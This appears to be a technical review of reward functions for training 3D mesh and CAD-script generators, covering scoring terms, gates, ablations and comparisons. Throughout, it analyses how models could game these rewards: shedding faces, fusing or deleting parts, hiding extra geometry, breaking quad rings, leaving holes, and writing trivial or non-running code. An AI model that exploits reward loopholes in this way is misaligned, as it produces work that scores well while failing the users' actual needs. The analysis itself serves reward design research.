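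For the quad terms, the scoring code first merges pairs of triangles that lie within 10 degrees of the same plane and form a quad with corners between 45 and 135 degrees. The strip term builds on earlier rewards for edge flow in *QuadGPT* (2025) and *Mesh-Pro* (2026), and the topology score comes from *Mesh-RFT*. The strip term divides by the number of quads and ignores triangles that the code could not merge. A mesh with one ring of four quads and 500 leftover triangles would have a perfect strip score. Its topology score, which includes the share of quads, would be low but has a smaller weight.

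Neither quad score measures whether a mesh is compact. The dense inputs score 0.711 for strips and 0.655 for topology, above MeshFlow's 0.466 and 0.575. A generator that could copy its input would get excellent shape scores and good quad scores, and only the face-count term would penalize it.

With these weights, the sum alone does not rule out a box either, so the gates have to reject it. Suppose, using invented scores, that a box with a fine grid of quads on each side replaces a chair. It scores 0.4 for silhouette, 0.5 for depth and 1 for everything else, for a total of 0.88. A good but imperfect chair might score 0.95 on both shape terms, 0.8 for strips, 0.7 for topology, 0.8 on each of the sliver, valence and two fragment terms, and 0.4 for face count, for a total of 0.87.

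The face-count target comes from the original model. Kwon takes the median face count of eight samples from the pre-trained MeshFlow, $F_{ref}$, and sets

$$F_t = \exp(4.60 + 0.471 \ln F_{ref})$$

If the median is 609, the target is about 2,040. The target exceeds any median below about 6,000, so on typical inputs the term rewards adding faces. After training, the average face count on the test objects was 728, still far below the target the formula implies.

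### From sixteen samples to training pairs

Kwon's method draws 16 meshes for each input and computes each mesh's reward. It then applies six gates, five of which depend on the other meshes in the group.

| Gate | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Chamfer distance to the input | At most 1.15 times the group median |
| Hausdorff distance to the input | At most 1.15 times the group median |
| Share of flipped faces | At most the group median plus 0.02 |
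| Number of tiny components | At most 1.5 times the group median plus 5 |
| Number of parts, ignoring stray pieces | At least half the group median |
| Decoding | The output decodes to a mesh |

The mesh with the highest reward among those that pass every gate becomes the winner. Any mesh that fails a gate becomes a loser with a weight of 1, whatever its reward. Even if the gridded box had the highest reward in a group of chairs, the model would still be trained against it. Setting its reward to zero instead would be less precise, because the strength of the push against it would then depend on the rest of the group.

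A mesh that passes all the gates can also be a loser, but only if its reward is at least half a standard deviation below the winner's. Its weight is its gap to the winner divided by the largest gap for that input. If the winner scores 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.08, a mesh at 0.77 is not a loser, because its gap of 0.03 is below the cutoff of 0.04. Meshes at 0.74, 0.70 and 0.60 have gaps of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20, so their weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 1. This avoids a problem in group-relative training, where tiny differences produce large updates.

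Four filters then remove pairs in which the winner is worse in some specific way:

- The winner's Chamfer distance to the input may be at most 2% higher than the loser's.
- The winner may leave at most 0.002 more of the input's surface uncovered.
- The winner must have at least 70% as many faces as the loser.
- The centre of the winner's bounding box may be at most 0.001 further from the input's centre.

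The face-count and centring filters apply to all losers, but the distance and coverage filters apply only to losers that passed the gates. So a mesh that follows the input very closely but fails a gate because it has too many tiny fragments becomes a loser with full weight, even if the winner fits the input less well. Training then pushes the model away from the good fit as well as the fragments. If no loser survives the filters, training skips the input.

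Each update uses up to three of the remaining losers. A flow model gives no direct probability for a finished mesh, so the preference loss uses the model's prediction error instead: a lower error on a mesh means that the model has become more inclined to produce it. As noted earlier, the loss can improve while both errors rise, and *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generators. Kwon therefore adds the winner's own error to the loss:

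$$L = L_{DPO} + \gamma\,\ell(w)$$

Here $\ell(w)$ is the prediction error on the winner and $\gamma$ is 1. The idea comes partly from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), which derives a related imitation term by training against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward. Kwon reports that the one run without the extra term was inconclusive.

Training changed only small adapter layers attached to the frozen model. It ran for two rounds, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 updates. The first round used an earlier version of the reward that lacked the silhouette and depth terms. The two rounds took about 10 hours in total on one graphics processor.

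### Shedding faces

When the reward lacked the face-count term, Kwon observed an exploit in which the meshes lost faces. A coarse mesh has fewer places for defects, and its large flat areas also merge easily into quads.

The face-count term alone penalizes shedding faces but does not rule it out. Halving the face count from the target lowers $r_{fc}$ from 1 to 0.6, which, at a weight of 0.15, lowers the total reward by 0.06. The scaled strip term has the same weight, so a rise of 0.4 in that term offsets the loss exactly. If all four structural terms improve together, a rise of about 0.17 in each is enough.

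The penalty can also be lower than 0.06. In the example with a target of 2,040, a mesh with 609 faces has a face-count score of only 0.30. Halving its faces brings the score to 0, a penalty of 0.045. Below about 360 faces the clipped term stays at 0, so the model could remove more faces with no further penalty.

The 70% rule partly closes this gap. If a 500-face mesh beats a 1,000-face mesh, the rule drops the pair, however large the difference in reward, but a 700-face winner just passes. A 30% reduction from the target face count lowers the reward by about 0.03, which a rise of 0.21 in the strip term would offset.

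But the rule removes a failing pair without changing which mesh wins. Suppose a mesh with 500 faces wins against meshes with 1,000, 900 and 600 faces. The first two pairs fail the rule and the third passes, so training still raises the probability of the sparse mesh, through both the remaining pair and the extra term on the winner's error. How often this happened is unclear, but it cannot have been the main effect, since the average face count rose by about a fifth over the original model's.

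Unlike the gates, the face-count target cannot drift as the model changes, because it depends on samples from the original model.

### Fused parts and loose fragments

The two fragment terms can be exploited in a different way. A model can reduce the number of stray pieces by deleting debris, but also by fusing small real parts into the body of the object or leaving them out. The gate on the number of parts guards against this. Kwon introduces the gate as a precaution and doesn't report a run in which the reward led the model to fuse parts, so this report classes the failure as anticipated.

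The gate on parts is loose, since a mesh with 6 parts still passes in a group with a median of 12. It also ignores stray pieces, which are defined by size and structure rather than by whether they belong to the object. Each leaf of a potted plant, for example, might be a single quad, which is two triangles with an open edge. If a leaf covers less than 1% of the surface, the scoring code treats it as debris. Removing it raises both fragment scores, and the gate doesn't count the loss, so the shape terms and distance checks would have to detect it.

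The final model's component counts suggest some overcorrection. On 156 of 200 objects, its count was closer to the artist's than the original model's was; it was further away on 39 and equally close on 5. On 35 objects, the original model produced more components than the artist and the final model produced fewer. These counts don't show whether parts were fused or deleted, or whether the fragment terms were responsible. But they are what one would expect if the fragment terms reduced the count too much and the gate was too loose to prevent it.

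Loose fragments are different because MeshFlow already produced them before any reward training. The gate on tiny components therefore responds to an observed defect of the base model, and Kwon doesn't report that the model learned to add fragments for reward. The gate mainly removes outliers, so if the typical mesh in a group has 20 tiny components, a mesh with 35 still passes. The two reward terms are meant to reduce the typical number.

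The definitions of those terms imply a gap that a model could in principle exploit. A small closed cube made of 12 triangles counts as neither tiny nor stray. Just beneath the surface, it would be hidden from the cameras and would barely affect the Chamfer distance. Each cube would add perfect quads on perfect rings, and its extra faces would bring a typical mesh closer to its face-count target. Nothing suggests that PostMesh does this, and MeshFlow may never produce such a cube.

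### The ablation

Kwon tested the method's components by removing them, retraining the model and scoring it on 200 objects outside the main test set. The defect score in the table is the share of surface area that an artist would need to repair. Fragmentation is the share of outputs with at least five more small components than the artist's mesh. Higher is better for the two quad scores, and lower is better for the defect score and fragmentation. Rows after the first give the change from the full setting.

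| Setting | Strips | Topology | Defects | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full setting | 0.746 | 0.672 | 0.111 | 0.663 |
| Without strip and topology terms | −0.142 | −0.044 | +0.018 | +0.047 |
| Also without sliver and valence terms | −0.201 | −0.066 | +0.033 | −0.045 |
| Without silhouette | −0.055 | −0.020 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Without depth | −0.097 | −0.033 | +0.013 | +0.035 |
| Without tiny and stray terms | −0.045 | −0.011 | +0.039 | +0.017 |
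| Imitating the winners only | −0.206 | −0.055 | +0.091 | +0.137 |
| Training with RAFT | −0.323 | −0.099 | +0.182 | +0.205 |
| Training with Flow-GRPO | −0.298 | −0.095 | +0.102 | +0.145 |

Removing the quad terms lowered the quad scores most, as one would expect. Removing the shape terms had more surprising effects. Without the depth term, the strip score fell by 0.097, about two thirds as much as it fell without the strip and topology terms. Removing either shape term also slightly improved agreement with the input, as measured by Chamfer distance. Removing the depth term affected fragmentation more than removing the two fragment terms did.

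The weights alone would suggest a different result, because removing the depth term raises the strip term's share of the total weight from about 14% to 17%, which should make training favour strips more strongly. One possible explanation is that good properties tend to occur together. A mesh with the right depth everywhere may come from a sample that was generated well overall, so its edges may be more regular too. The depth term would help training pick such samples as winners. The gates and filters could explain why the Chamfer distance didn't suffer, since they check it whether or not the reward contains a shape term.

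Chance is another possible explanation. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated training runs. Every removal lowered the strip score, even when the removed terms had no obvious connection to quads. The terms may all support one another, or the full setting may have had a lucky run. The loss of 0.201 from removing all four structural terms is hard to dismiss as chance, but a change of 0.045 or 0.055 could be normal variation between runs.

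Other papers report similar interactions. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a language model to use software tools with five reward terms. Without the term for the quality of tool-call arguments, one benchmark score fell by 4.2 points while another rose, because the model made calls more aggressively. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct answer structure was about as accurate on the individual elements as one rewarded for those elements directly.

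A term's name is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Someone who saw the Chamfer distance improve after removing the depth term might conclude that the term was useless and look for the cause of worse quads among the quad terms. Similarly, a good strip score after training doesn't prove that the strip term caused it. An ablation has to include every measure of interest for every removal, preferably over several runs.

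### Replacing the preference loss

The last three rows of the table concern how training uses the scores. Imitating only the winners lowered the strip score by 0.206. PostMesh improved on MeshFlow by 0.338 on the main test set, so imitation probably kept less than half of the gain. Kwon concludes that most of the improvement comes from the preference loss rather than from selecting good samples alone.

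RAFT also learns only from its highest-reward outputs. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe drawing several outputs per input, keeping the one with the highest reward, training on the selected outputs and repeating the cycle with the improved model. They argue that this makes reward hacking easier to notice because people can inspect the selected samples. In Kwon's test, RAFT did worse than plain imitation and had a defect score of 0.293. MeshFlow without any reward training has a score of 0.206 on the main test set, though the two sets contain different objects.

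Flow-GRPO did little better. It adds noise to each step of the flow model's otherwise deterministic generation, which gives each step a probability that group-relative training can raise or lower. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for images. With groups of the same size, Flow-GRPO performed much better than imitation of the best image in each group or preference training on the best and worst.

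Several differences could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues trained on 24 processors and kept drawing new samples, while Kwon used one processor and describes the ablation as retraining on the same candidates. If that includes the Flow-GRPO run, Flow-GRPO was missing the fresh samples it relies on. Kwon's preference method also has gates, filters and several weighted losers per input, which the image version lacked. The result therefore supports the full PostMesh method with little compute more than preference pairs in general. *Flow Matching Reinforcement for 3D Mesh Generation via Dynamic Homing Optimization* (2026) reports that an objective that steers bad samples towards good ones outperforms both preference-based and GRPO-style training on 3D shapes.

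### The defects that remain

On the main test set, PostMesh raised the strip score from 0.466 to 0.804 and the topology score from 0.575 to 0.706. Both scores are closely related to reward terms, but the model also improved on properties that the reward did not include and in a blind comparison. The defect score fell from 0.206 to 0.121.

Fragmentation improved much less. The share of outputs with at least five more small components than the artist's mesh fell from 0.743 to 0.647. This may be partly because the test counts every component below 1% of the surface area, while the reward does not count small closed pieces with more than four faces. The loose gate on tiny components may also contribute.

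Conventional software avoids this defect almost entirely. Kwon simplified the dense inputs with a standard algorithm that merges edges step by step. Only 8.3% of the results counted as fragmented, the same share as for the inputs, and the defect score was 0.024. But the algorithm's strip score was only 0.321, so an artist would get a cleaner surface with a much less useful layout. No reward term directly measures how well sharp creases match the artist's mesh, and PostMesh barely changed this. Some of its outputs still have uneven layouts or tiny loose pieces, and the same input can give a worse mesh with a different random seed.

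## Mesh-Pro and its predecessors: a topology reward behind all-or-nothing gates

PostMesh's quad terms build on *Mesh-RFT*, *QuadGPT* and *Mesh-Pro*. The three papers share several authors, and all describe generators that take points sampled from an object's surface and write a mesh as a sequence of tokens. They also use similar measures. Mesh-RFT and QuadGPT compare meshes in pairs, and a mesh wins only if it is better on every measure. Mesh-Pro instead calculates a single reward from the quad layout and cancels it if the mesh fails either of two gates.

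### Mesh-RFT: winning on three measures at once

Mesh-RFT uses the boundary edge ratio, the Hausdorff distance to the input and a topology score:

$$TS = 0.4\,s_{quad} + 0.2\,s_{angle} + 0.3\,s_{side} + 0.1\,s_{neighbour}$$

The first part is the share of faces that are quads after the scoring code merges triangles. The second falls as corner angles move away from 90 degrees. Half of the third compares opposite sides of each quad, and the other half compares each side with the longest. The last part is higher when neighbouring quads have similar proportions. A cube scores 1. A mesh of identical rectangles, each ten times as long as wide, still scores 0.93 because its opposite sides match and its corners are square.

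Unlike a weighted sum, the pair rule doesn't let a better score on one measure make up for a worse score on another, so the cube beats a good chair only if it is also closer to the input shape.

This strictness reduces the number of training pairs. If the three measures were unrelated, one mesh would beat the other on all three in a quarter of pairs, or 7 of the 28 possible. As printed, the rule also requires the winner to have a strictly lower boundary edge ratio, so two fully closed meshes never form a pair, even if one has excellent quads and the other has none. Objects that the model already closes reliably therefore provide no training signal about quads.

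*Mesh-RFT* tests the effect of using fewer measures. When Hausdorff distance alone decided the pairs, that distance fell from 0.320 to 0.292, but the topology score also fell, from 76.5 to 75.7 out of 100. With all three measures, the distance fell further, to 0.263, and the topology score rose to 77.9. Adding two structural measures improved the shape more than selecting for shape alone, which is a little surprising. This is possibly because a mesh that wins on all three measures is more likely to be better overall than one that wins on a single noisy distance.

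The final version also masked the loss, so that training reinforced only the well-formed quads of the winner and discouraged only the badly formed faces of the loser. This lowered the distance to 0.241 and raised the topology score to 79.4.

### QuadGPT: longer strips and fewer fractures

QuadGPT generates quads directly instead of leaving them to a merging step. It trains on segments of long meshes, which makes holes harder to measure because an unfinished mesh always has an open rim where generation stopped. The model generates faces from the bottom of the object to the top, so any opening below the last face is one it failed to close. Its fracture measure therefore counts a face on a boundary only if the whole face lies no higher than the lowest point of the last face generated.

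For the quad layout, the code finds strips that close into rings and strips that don't, called lines. The appendix of *QuadGPT* lists two quantities to maximise, the share of faces on rings and the average length of the lines. The pair rule itself requires the winner to have a longer average length and a lower fracture rate.

Neither condition measures the distance to the input shape, although a quality filter removed some candidates before the comparison. The omission doesn't seem to have done harm. After reward training, the average distance fell from 0.065 to 0.057 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.167 to 0.147. The quad ratio (the share of faces that are quads) rose from 72% to 80%.

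Most of that rise did not depend on the strip measure. In this ablation, a version trained on segments with only the fracture penalty reached a quad ratio of 78%, and adding the strip measure raised it by two percentage points. The strip measure was designed to improve the quad layout, and it may have done so in ways the ratio doesn't capture.

### Mesh-Pro's formula

Mesh-Pro replaces the pair rule with a reward:

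$$R = \begin{cases} 0.1\,N_{ring} + N_{line}^2 & \text{if } B < 1 \text{ and } D < 0.1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N_{ring}$ and $N_{line}$ are the numbers of quad rings and quad lines, $B$ is the number of bad faces found by a ray check, and $D$ is the Hausdorff distance. Since $B$ is a whole number, a single bad face removes the entire reward. If $D$ uses the model's own coordinates, which run from −0.95 to 0.95, the limit of 0.1 is about a twentieth of the object's longest side.

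Training samples four meshes for each input. It subtracts the group's lowest reward from each reward, then divides each difference by their sum. The results are weights in a ranking loss, which extends preference pairs to several outputs and pushes each mesh above those with lower rewards. For example, rewards of 400, 100, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.80, 0.20, 0.002 and 0. If all four meshes fail a gate, all the weights are 0 and the group provides no training signal, which can happen with any hard gate.

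Ten lines earn 100 and twenty earn 400, while ten rings earn 1. Going from 20 lines to 21 adds 41, as much as 410 extra rings. Rings therefore have almost no influence on the reward once a mesh has a few lines.

The formula rewards breaking rings, even though they are the structure that artists value most. A plain cube has three rings and no lines, so it earns 0.3. Splitting one face into two triangles turns two of the rings into lines and raises the reward to 4.1. The surface stays closed and its shape doesn't change, so the cube still passes both gates.

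The problem remains under the appendix's definition of a line, which sets no minimum length and counts any path that runs out of quads, whether it meets a hole or a triangle. The number of lines matters, regardless of their length. The table applies this definition to simple arrangements of quads, with triangles around the sheets to keep the overall surface closed.

| Arrangement | Lines | Average line length | Topology reward |
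|---|---|---|---|
| 100 quads covering a closed, doughnut-shaped tube | 0 (20 rings) | – | 2 |
| 100 quads in one 10 × 10 sheet | 20 | 10 | 400 |
| 100 quads in four 5 × 5 sheets | 40 | 5 | 1,600 |
| 100 quads, none touching another | 200 | 1 | 40,000 |
| 400 quads in one 20 × 20 sheet | 40 | 20 | 1,600 |

For the same number of quads, the formula gives scattered quads the highest reward and the tube made entirely of rings the lowest. Scattered quads rank last by QuadGPT's average length among the four arrangements that have lines.

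The last row concerns the number of faces. A square sheet with $n$ quads along each side has $2n$ lines, so its reward is $4n^2$, four times its number of quads. Splitting every quad into four therefore quadruples the reward. The formula has no penalty for extra faces, and a finer mesh can usually follow the input shape more closely, which helps it pass the distance gate.

Parts of the training setup limit this. During training, the reward scores segments of at most 36,864 tokens rather than complete meshes. At twelve tokens per face, that is 3,072 faces, so a mesh that is already longer gains little from adding more. Adding faces also raises the chance that one is bad. The ranking loss, like DPO, discourages large departures from the original model.

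This analysis is based on the published formula. *Mesh-Pro* reports neither scattered quads nor a growing face count. Its outputs average about 8,000 faces, but without the same figure for the model before reward training, we can't tell whether the reward made meshes denser. The paper acknowledges that the model lacks fine control over face count, and *QuadGPT* reports that simply giving its model a target number didn't work.

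The printed definition also may not match the code exactly. Taken literally, the pseudocode counts an edge between two triangles as a line, because the path from that edge ends immediately. A closed mesh of 1,000 triangles has 1,500 edges and would score 2.25 million. Training on such a reward should have produced more triangles, but the model learned to produce more quads. The real code probably skips these edges and may differ from the pseudocode in other ways.

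### Why boundary edges punish good objects

Mesh-RFT and QuadGPT look for damage along boundary edges. This works for an object that should be one closed surface, but artists often build objects from separate parts and leave the hidden ends open. For example, the handle of a mug may be a tube whose two open ends sit inside the mug's wall. Closing them would add faces that nobody can see.

Suppose the tube has eight sides and the whole mug has about 500 quads, and so roughly 1,000 edges. The two open ends contribute 16 boundary edges, for a ratio of 0.016. *Mesh-RFT* treats a ratio above 0.002 as a sign of possible damage, and this one is eight times that. On this measure, a mesh that fuses the handle to the mug scores better than one that keeps them apart, even though an artist may want to move or replace the handle separately.

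This error would be rare in Mesh-RFT's mostly closed training data. The model's outputs have an average ratio of 0.0015 for dense AI-generated inputs but 0.0182 for artist-made inputs. Open parts could explain some of that difference, but so could real holes.

*Mesh-Pro* makes this criticism of both earlier systems and gives the example of a good object made of several parts, with boundary edges between them. A reward based on those edges would discourage the model from producing such an object.

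### How the ray check works

Mesh-Pro's replacement relies on the fact that every face has a front and a back. On a well-made solid object, a straight line from outside always meets the front of a face first. If it meets the back, it has probably passed through a hole and hit the far wall from inside. The check has three steps:

1. The code sends a dense grid of parallel rays at the mesh from several directions and counts how many hit the back of a face. If no more than 1 hit in 2,000 does so, the mesh counts as intact and the check stops.
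2. Otherwise, the code places fixed viewpoints around the object and finds the vertices visible from them. It sends many rays from each viewpoint to random points close to each of these vertices. One hit on the back of a face is enough to mark the vertex as bad.
3. The faces that touch bad vertices become candidates. The code keeps only those on a boundary edge, and these are the bad faces.

The check passes the mug because rays from outside hit the front of its wall or handle before reaching the hidden openings. It also runs on the complete mesh, before training cuts the mesh into segments, so the cuts don't create false holes and each segment inherits only the bad faces within it.

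The third step still uses boundary edges, so the check can miss faults that don't involve them. If every face of a closed cube points inwards, every ray hits the back of a face. But the cube has no boundary edges, so the list of bad faces is empty and the cube passes. A single flipped face in an otherwise closed surface passes for the same reason.

The check can also miss a hole because of its position. A hole deep inside a vase may be invisible from all the viewpoints. If a solid object sits just behind a hole, rays pass through and hit the object's front, so the check doesn't flag them. A small enough hole can stay within the allowance of 1 in 2,000 and never reach the second step. Loose fragments pass if they are closed, because the check detects only faces seen from the wrong side.

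The check can also flag valid geometry as bad. A leaf or a cape is often a single sheet of faces. A ray from behind hits the back of the sheet, which has boundary edges all round, so its faces count as bad and the reward for that segment drops to zero. The ray check fixes the problem for parts whose open ends are out of sight, but probably not for visible sheets. These gaps follow from the published steps, and the paper doesn't report a model that learned to exploit them.

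### More quads, almost as many broken meshes

*Mesh-Pro* measures damage after training with the broken ratio, the share of meshes that fail a ray test. The test casts rays at a mesh from six sides and counts it as broken if more than 1% of the hits land on the back of a face. This is less strict than the first step of the reward's check but works in a similar way, so the broken ratio isn't a fully independent measure.

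The next table compares two ways of writing a mesh as tokens. In the older scheme, which follows QuadGPT, the model must choose between a triangle and a quad at the start of each face. In the new scheme, it writes three corners and then either adds a fourth or ends the face. Experts ranked the outputs of the four models from 0 (worst) to 3 (best).

| Tokenisation | Reward training | Quad ratio | Broken ratio | Hausdorff distance | Expert ranking |
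|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Before | 72% | 38% | 0.122 | 1.2 |
| Older | After | 80% | 46% | 0.160 | 1.8 |
| New | Before | 55% | 24% | 0.103 | 0.9 |
| New | After | 81% | 22% | 0.090 | 2.1 |

With the new scheme, reward training raised the quad ratio by 26 percentage points but lowered the broken ratio by only 2. Part of the gain in quad ratio offset a bias towards triangles in the pre-trained model, which arose because the scheme made it easy to stop after three corners. After reward training, both schemes reached about the same quad ratio.

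The broken ratio hardly depended on the training algorithm either. Training with DPO, GRPO or the ranking loss gave quad ratios of 75%, 68% and 81%, but all three left between 22% and 23% of meshes broken. The all-or-nothing gate may be one reason. A mesh with one bad face gets the same zero reward as a mesh with a hundred, so removing bad faces doesn't raise the reward until none are left.

Much of the remaining damage is minor. If a mesh counts as broken only when more than 10% of the hits land on the back of a face, the share of broken meshes falls from 22% to 1% for the final model, but only from 91% to 69% for the earlier generator DeepMesh. *Mesh-Pro* adds that automatic tools routinely repair such minor defects in game production.

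When the researchers removed the ray check and trained on the rest of the reward, the broken ratio rose substantially. The full reward had left that ratio almost unchanged, so the ray check's main effect was probably to stop the topology reward from raising it.

The formula could explain the rise. Removing one quad from the middle of a 10 × 10 sheet splits two of its lines, so the sheet has 22 lines instead of 20 and its reward rises from 400 to 484. Without the ray check, a small hole therefore increases the reward, as long as the Hausdorff distance stays below its limit. Nobody has shown that the model exploited exactly this, but the run is the closest these three papers come to an observed case of reward hacking.

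### A trade-off that experts preferred

The results for the older tokenisation are harder to classify. After reward training, the model produced more broken meshes and its meshes matched the input shape less closely, yet experts ranked its output higher than before.

If the average Hausdorff distance of 0.160 is on the same scale as the gate's limit of 0.1, a typical output at that distance would get no reward, so the reward can't have encouraged this damage directly. But a policy can still increase its average reward while failing the gates more often, if the meshes that pass score high enough. Suppose one model passes the gates 60% of the time with 10 lines per mesh, for an average reward of 60, and another passes 50% of the time with 20 lines per mesh, for an average of 200. The second model fails more often but gets more than three times the reward. Mesh-Pro's training rescales rewards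 within each group, which weakens this effect without removing it. The damage could also be a side effect of unstable training, and a few badly damaged meshes could account for much of the rise in the average distance.

The experts' preference counts against calling this hacking. They had to consider both damage and quad layout, and to treat a mesh with too many broken areas as poor, but they still favoured better quads. They ranked the new scheme's model as it stood before reward training last, although it had far fewer broken meshes than either version of the older scheme's model. In the comparison with other systems on dense inputs, QuadGPT likewise had more broken meshes than Mesh-RFT (50% against 40%) but a higher average rank (4.5 against 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6).

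However, an average rank can hide a serious loss. The broken ratio rose by 8 percentage points, or about one mesh in twelve, while the improvement in quads could benefit most of the others. Someone who edits meshes by hand might gladly accept that, but someone who needs closed surfaces for 3D printing might not. *Mesh-Pro* says that intact surfaces take priority over elegant topology, and by that standard the training made the older model worse. On balance, this looks more like a trade-off that artists accept than like gaming, but it is not the one the gates were supposed to enforce.

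*Mesh-Pro* does use the term reward hacking for a different problem, warning that the topology reward may lead to unnatural edge flow around joints late in training. It doesn't document an example, so this is weaker evidence than the run without the ray check, but the formula makes the warning plausible. An elbow bends well when rings of quads run around the arm, and a ring is worth only 0.1. Neither gate would detect strips that cross the elbow at an awkward angle, because the surface would still be closed and in the right place. *Mesh-Pro* proposes training a reward model on human feedback to improve on the current rules. *QuadGPT* suggests the same because its formula can't capture everything artists care about.

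## CAD programs: rewards for code that runs and shapes that match

A CAD program with one invalid command usually produces no shape, whereas a mesh with one broken face still has a surface to measure. Rewards for CAD programs therefore score both whether the code runs and whether the shape is right. These rewards differ mainly in how much they give to code that fails.

The generators are language models, some of which also accept images. Given a description, a picture, an engineering drawing or a mesh, the model writes a script, usually for CadQuery, a Python library for 3D design. The script draws flat profiles, extrudes them into solids, drills holes and rounds edges. A geometry engine runs the script to build the solid, and the scorer compares it with a target. Engineers value these scripts because they can change one number, such as the diameter of a hole, and rebuild the part.

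### Three rewards for running code

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-Coder*, add a format score to a geometric score:

$$R = \lambda_{geo} R_{geo} + \lambda_{fmt} R_{fmt}, \qquad R_{geo} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < 10^{-5} \\ 1 - 0.99\,\dfrac{d-10^{-5}}{0.5-10^{-5}} & \text{if } 10^{-5} \le d \le 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } d > 0.5 \text{ or the code fails} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is a Chamfer distance, the sum of the mean squared nearest-neighbor distances in both directions. The format score is 1 if the output contains a reasoning block and a Python code block, even if the code doesn't run, and 0 otherwise.

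Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, describe a system called CAD-RL that uses execution as a multiplying gate:

$$R = R_{exec}\,[\lambda_{geom}\,\text{IoU} + \lambda_{eval} R_{eval}]$$

$R_{exec}$ is 1 if the script runs without an error and 0 otherwise. $R_{eval}$ is a score from the language model GPT-4o, which judges whether the program follows the design intent. Niu and colleagues chose a gate so that malformed programs would get no reward from the other terms. *CME-CAD* (2025) also requires the correct format.

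Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ConCAD*, use a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{exec} + 0.3\,R_{con} + \text{IoU}$$

$R_{exec}$ is 1 if the script runs and produces a solid with a volume above zero. $R_{con}$ is the share of the reference program's design relations, such as mirrored features or proportions, that a pattern search also finds in the text of the generated script. A script that fails to execute loses only the IoU term and the 0.1 for execution, although the paper calls execution a gate. The remaining credit is deliberate, because a group of failing scripts would otherwise all score zero and provide no training signal.

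| System | Script that fails but is otherwise well written | Plain box that runs and has an IoU of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CAD-Coder | $\lambda_{fmt}$ | $\lambda_{fmt}$ plus a share of $\lambda_{geo}$ that depends on distance |
| CAD-RL | 0 | $0.4\lambda_{geom}$ plus the judge's score |
| ConCAD | Up to 0.3 | 0.5, plus up to 0.3 for matching patterns |

CAD-Coder's geometric score is high even for crude shapes. If every sampled point lies 0.1 from the other surface, the squared distances add up to 0.02 and the score is 0.96. Shapes that are already accurate get nearly identical scores. Guan and colleagues' model had a median distance of 0.00033 after supervised training on example programs and 0.00017 after the full method, which give scores of 0.9994 and 0.9997. The mean distance fell much further, from 0.075 to 0.0065, so most of the improvement came from fixing a minority of very bad outputs,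 where the reward changes most steeply.

### Cubes and scripts that don't run

Zhai and colleagues warn that rewarding the model only for code that runs drives it towards trivial solids such as a cube, while rewarding only code patterns tends to produce dense scripts that are full of plausible commands but don't run.

When a reward depends only on whether the code runs, a one-command script is the safest choice, because each extra command adds another chance of an error. Gates that require flawless meshes favour meshes with few faces in a similar way.

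*ConCAD* gives both failures as motivation for its reward but doesn't show either in an experiment. Every version in its ablation keeps the execution term. When the reward had execution and code-pattern terms but no IoU term, 99% of the programs still ran. Their IoU fell from 0.717 to 0.654, while a separate measure of design relations in the finished solids rose slightly, from 0.903 to 0.908. This fits the idea that code patterns are a poor guide to shape. However, training on execution and IoU also lowered IoU, to 0.700, so some of the drop may be variation between runs.

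In *DrawScore*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the first failure. They trained the same model on several rewards, one of which gave 1 for any script that produced a valid solid and 0 otherwise. In the table, where higher scores are better throughout, F-score measures how much of the two surfaces matches in position and direction. DrawScore compares the lines in front, top and side drawings of the two parts.

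| Reward | Valid outputs | IoU | F-score | DrawScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 75.2% | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.242 |
| Validity only | 86.9% | 0.358 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| IoU | 93.5% | 0.484 | 0.407 | 0.263 |
| Distance between sharp edges | 84.3% | 0.376 | 0.313 | 0.220 |
| DrawScore | 89.5% | 0.445 | 0.369 | 0.272 |

The validity reward increased the share of valid outputs but lowered the F-score by more than a third. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model moved towards coarser shapes. They don't report a collapse to cubes, and IoU rose slightly. If failed programs count as zero in these averages, IoU per valid output fell from about 0.45 to 0.41, so the overall rise came entirely from having more valid outputs. Another 200 training steps with DrawScore as the reward largely reversed the damage, bringing the F-score up to 0.369.

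The IoU reward produced more valid programs than the validity reward did, although the IoU run had twice as many steps. A script that fails has no shape to overlap with the target, so a shape reward already favours code that runs. *Ortho2CAD* (Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) likewise used IoU as the only reward and gave zero to invalid code. Its trained model produced valid code for every drawing in four test sets, but its average IoU ranged from 0.30 to 0.78, so even a perfect execution rate is little evidence that the shapes match.

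None of the published runs covered here shows the second failure, the dense script that doesn't run. Guan and colleagues did see a model's code stop running, but under a purely geometric reward. When they removed everything except the Chamfer term, the model began to write invalid code after about 200 steps, and training halted because the scorer had no solids to measure. Invalid code earns nothing under their formula, so this was probably unstable training rather than reward hacking. It is unclear why the format score prevented it, since that score doesn't test whether code runs, but it may have helped by keeping the code in a block that the scorer could find.

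### A high overlap with the holes missing

A model can leave out a plate's bolt holes and still get a high IoU, even though the part can't be bolted to anything. Suppose the holes remove 2% of a flat plate's volume. The true part lies entirely inside the model's plain plate, so the shared volume is 98% of the combined volume and the IoU is 0.98.

Drilling the holes in the wrong places scores lower. The shared volume is 0.96, because it excludes both the true holes and the misplaced ones, and the combined volume is 1. If a model places either all the holes correctly or all of them incorrectly, drilling scores higher on average than leaving them out only when the model is right more than half the time.

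The plain plate is also the part's bounding box, the smallest box that contains it. The IoU of a part and its bounding box is therefore the fraction of the box that the part fills. This IoU is 0.98 for this part but only 0.3 for a bracket that fills 30% of its box.

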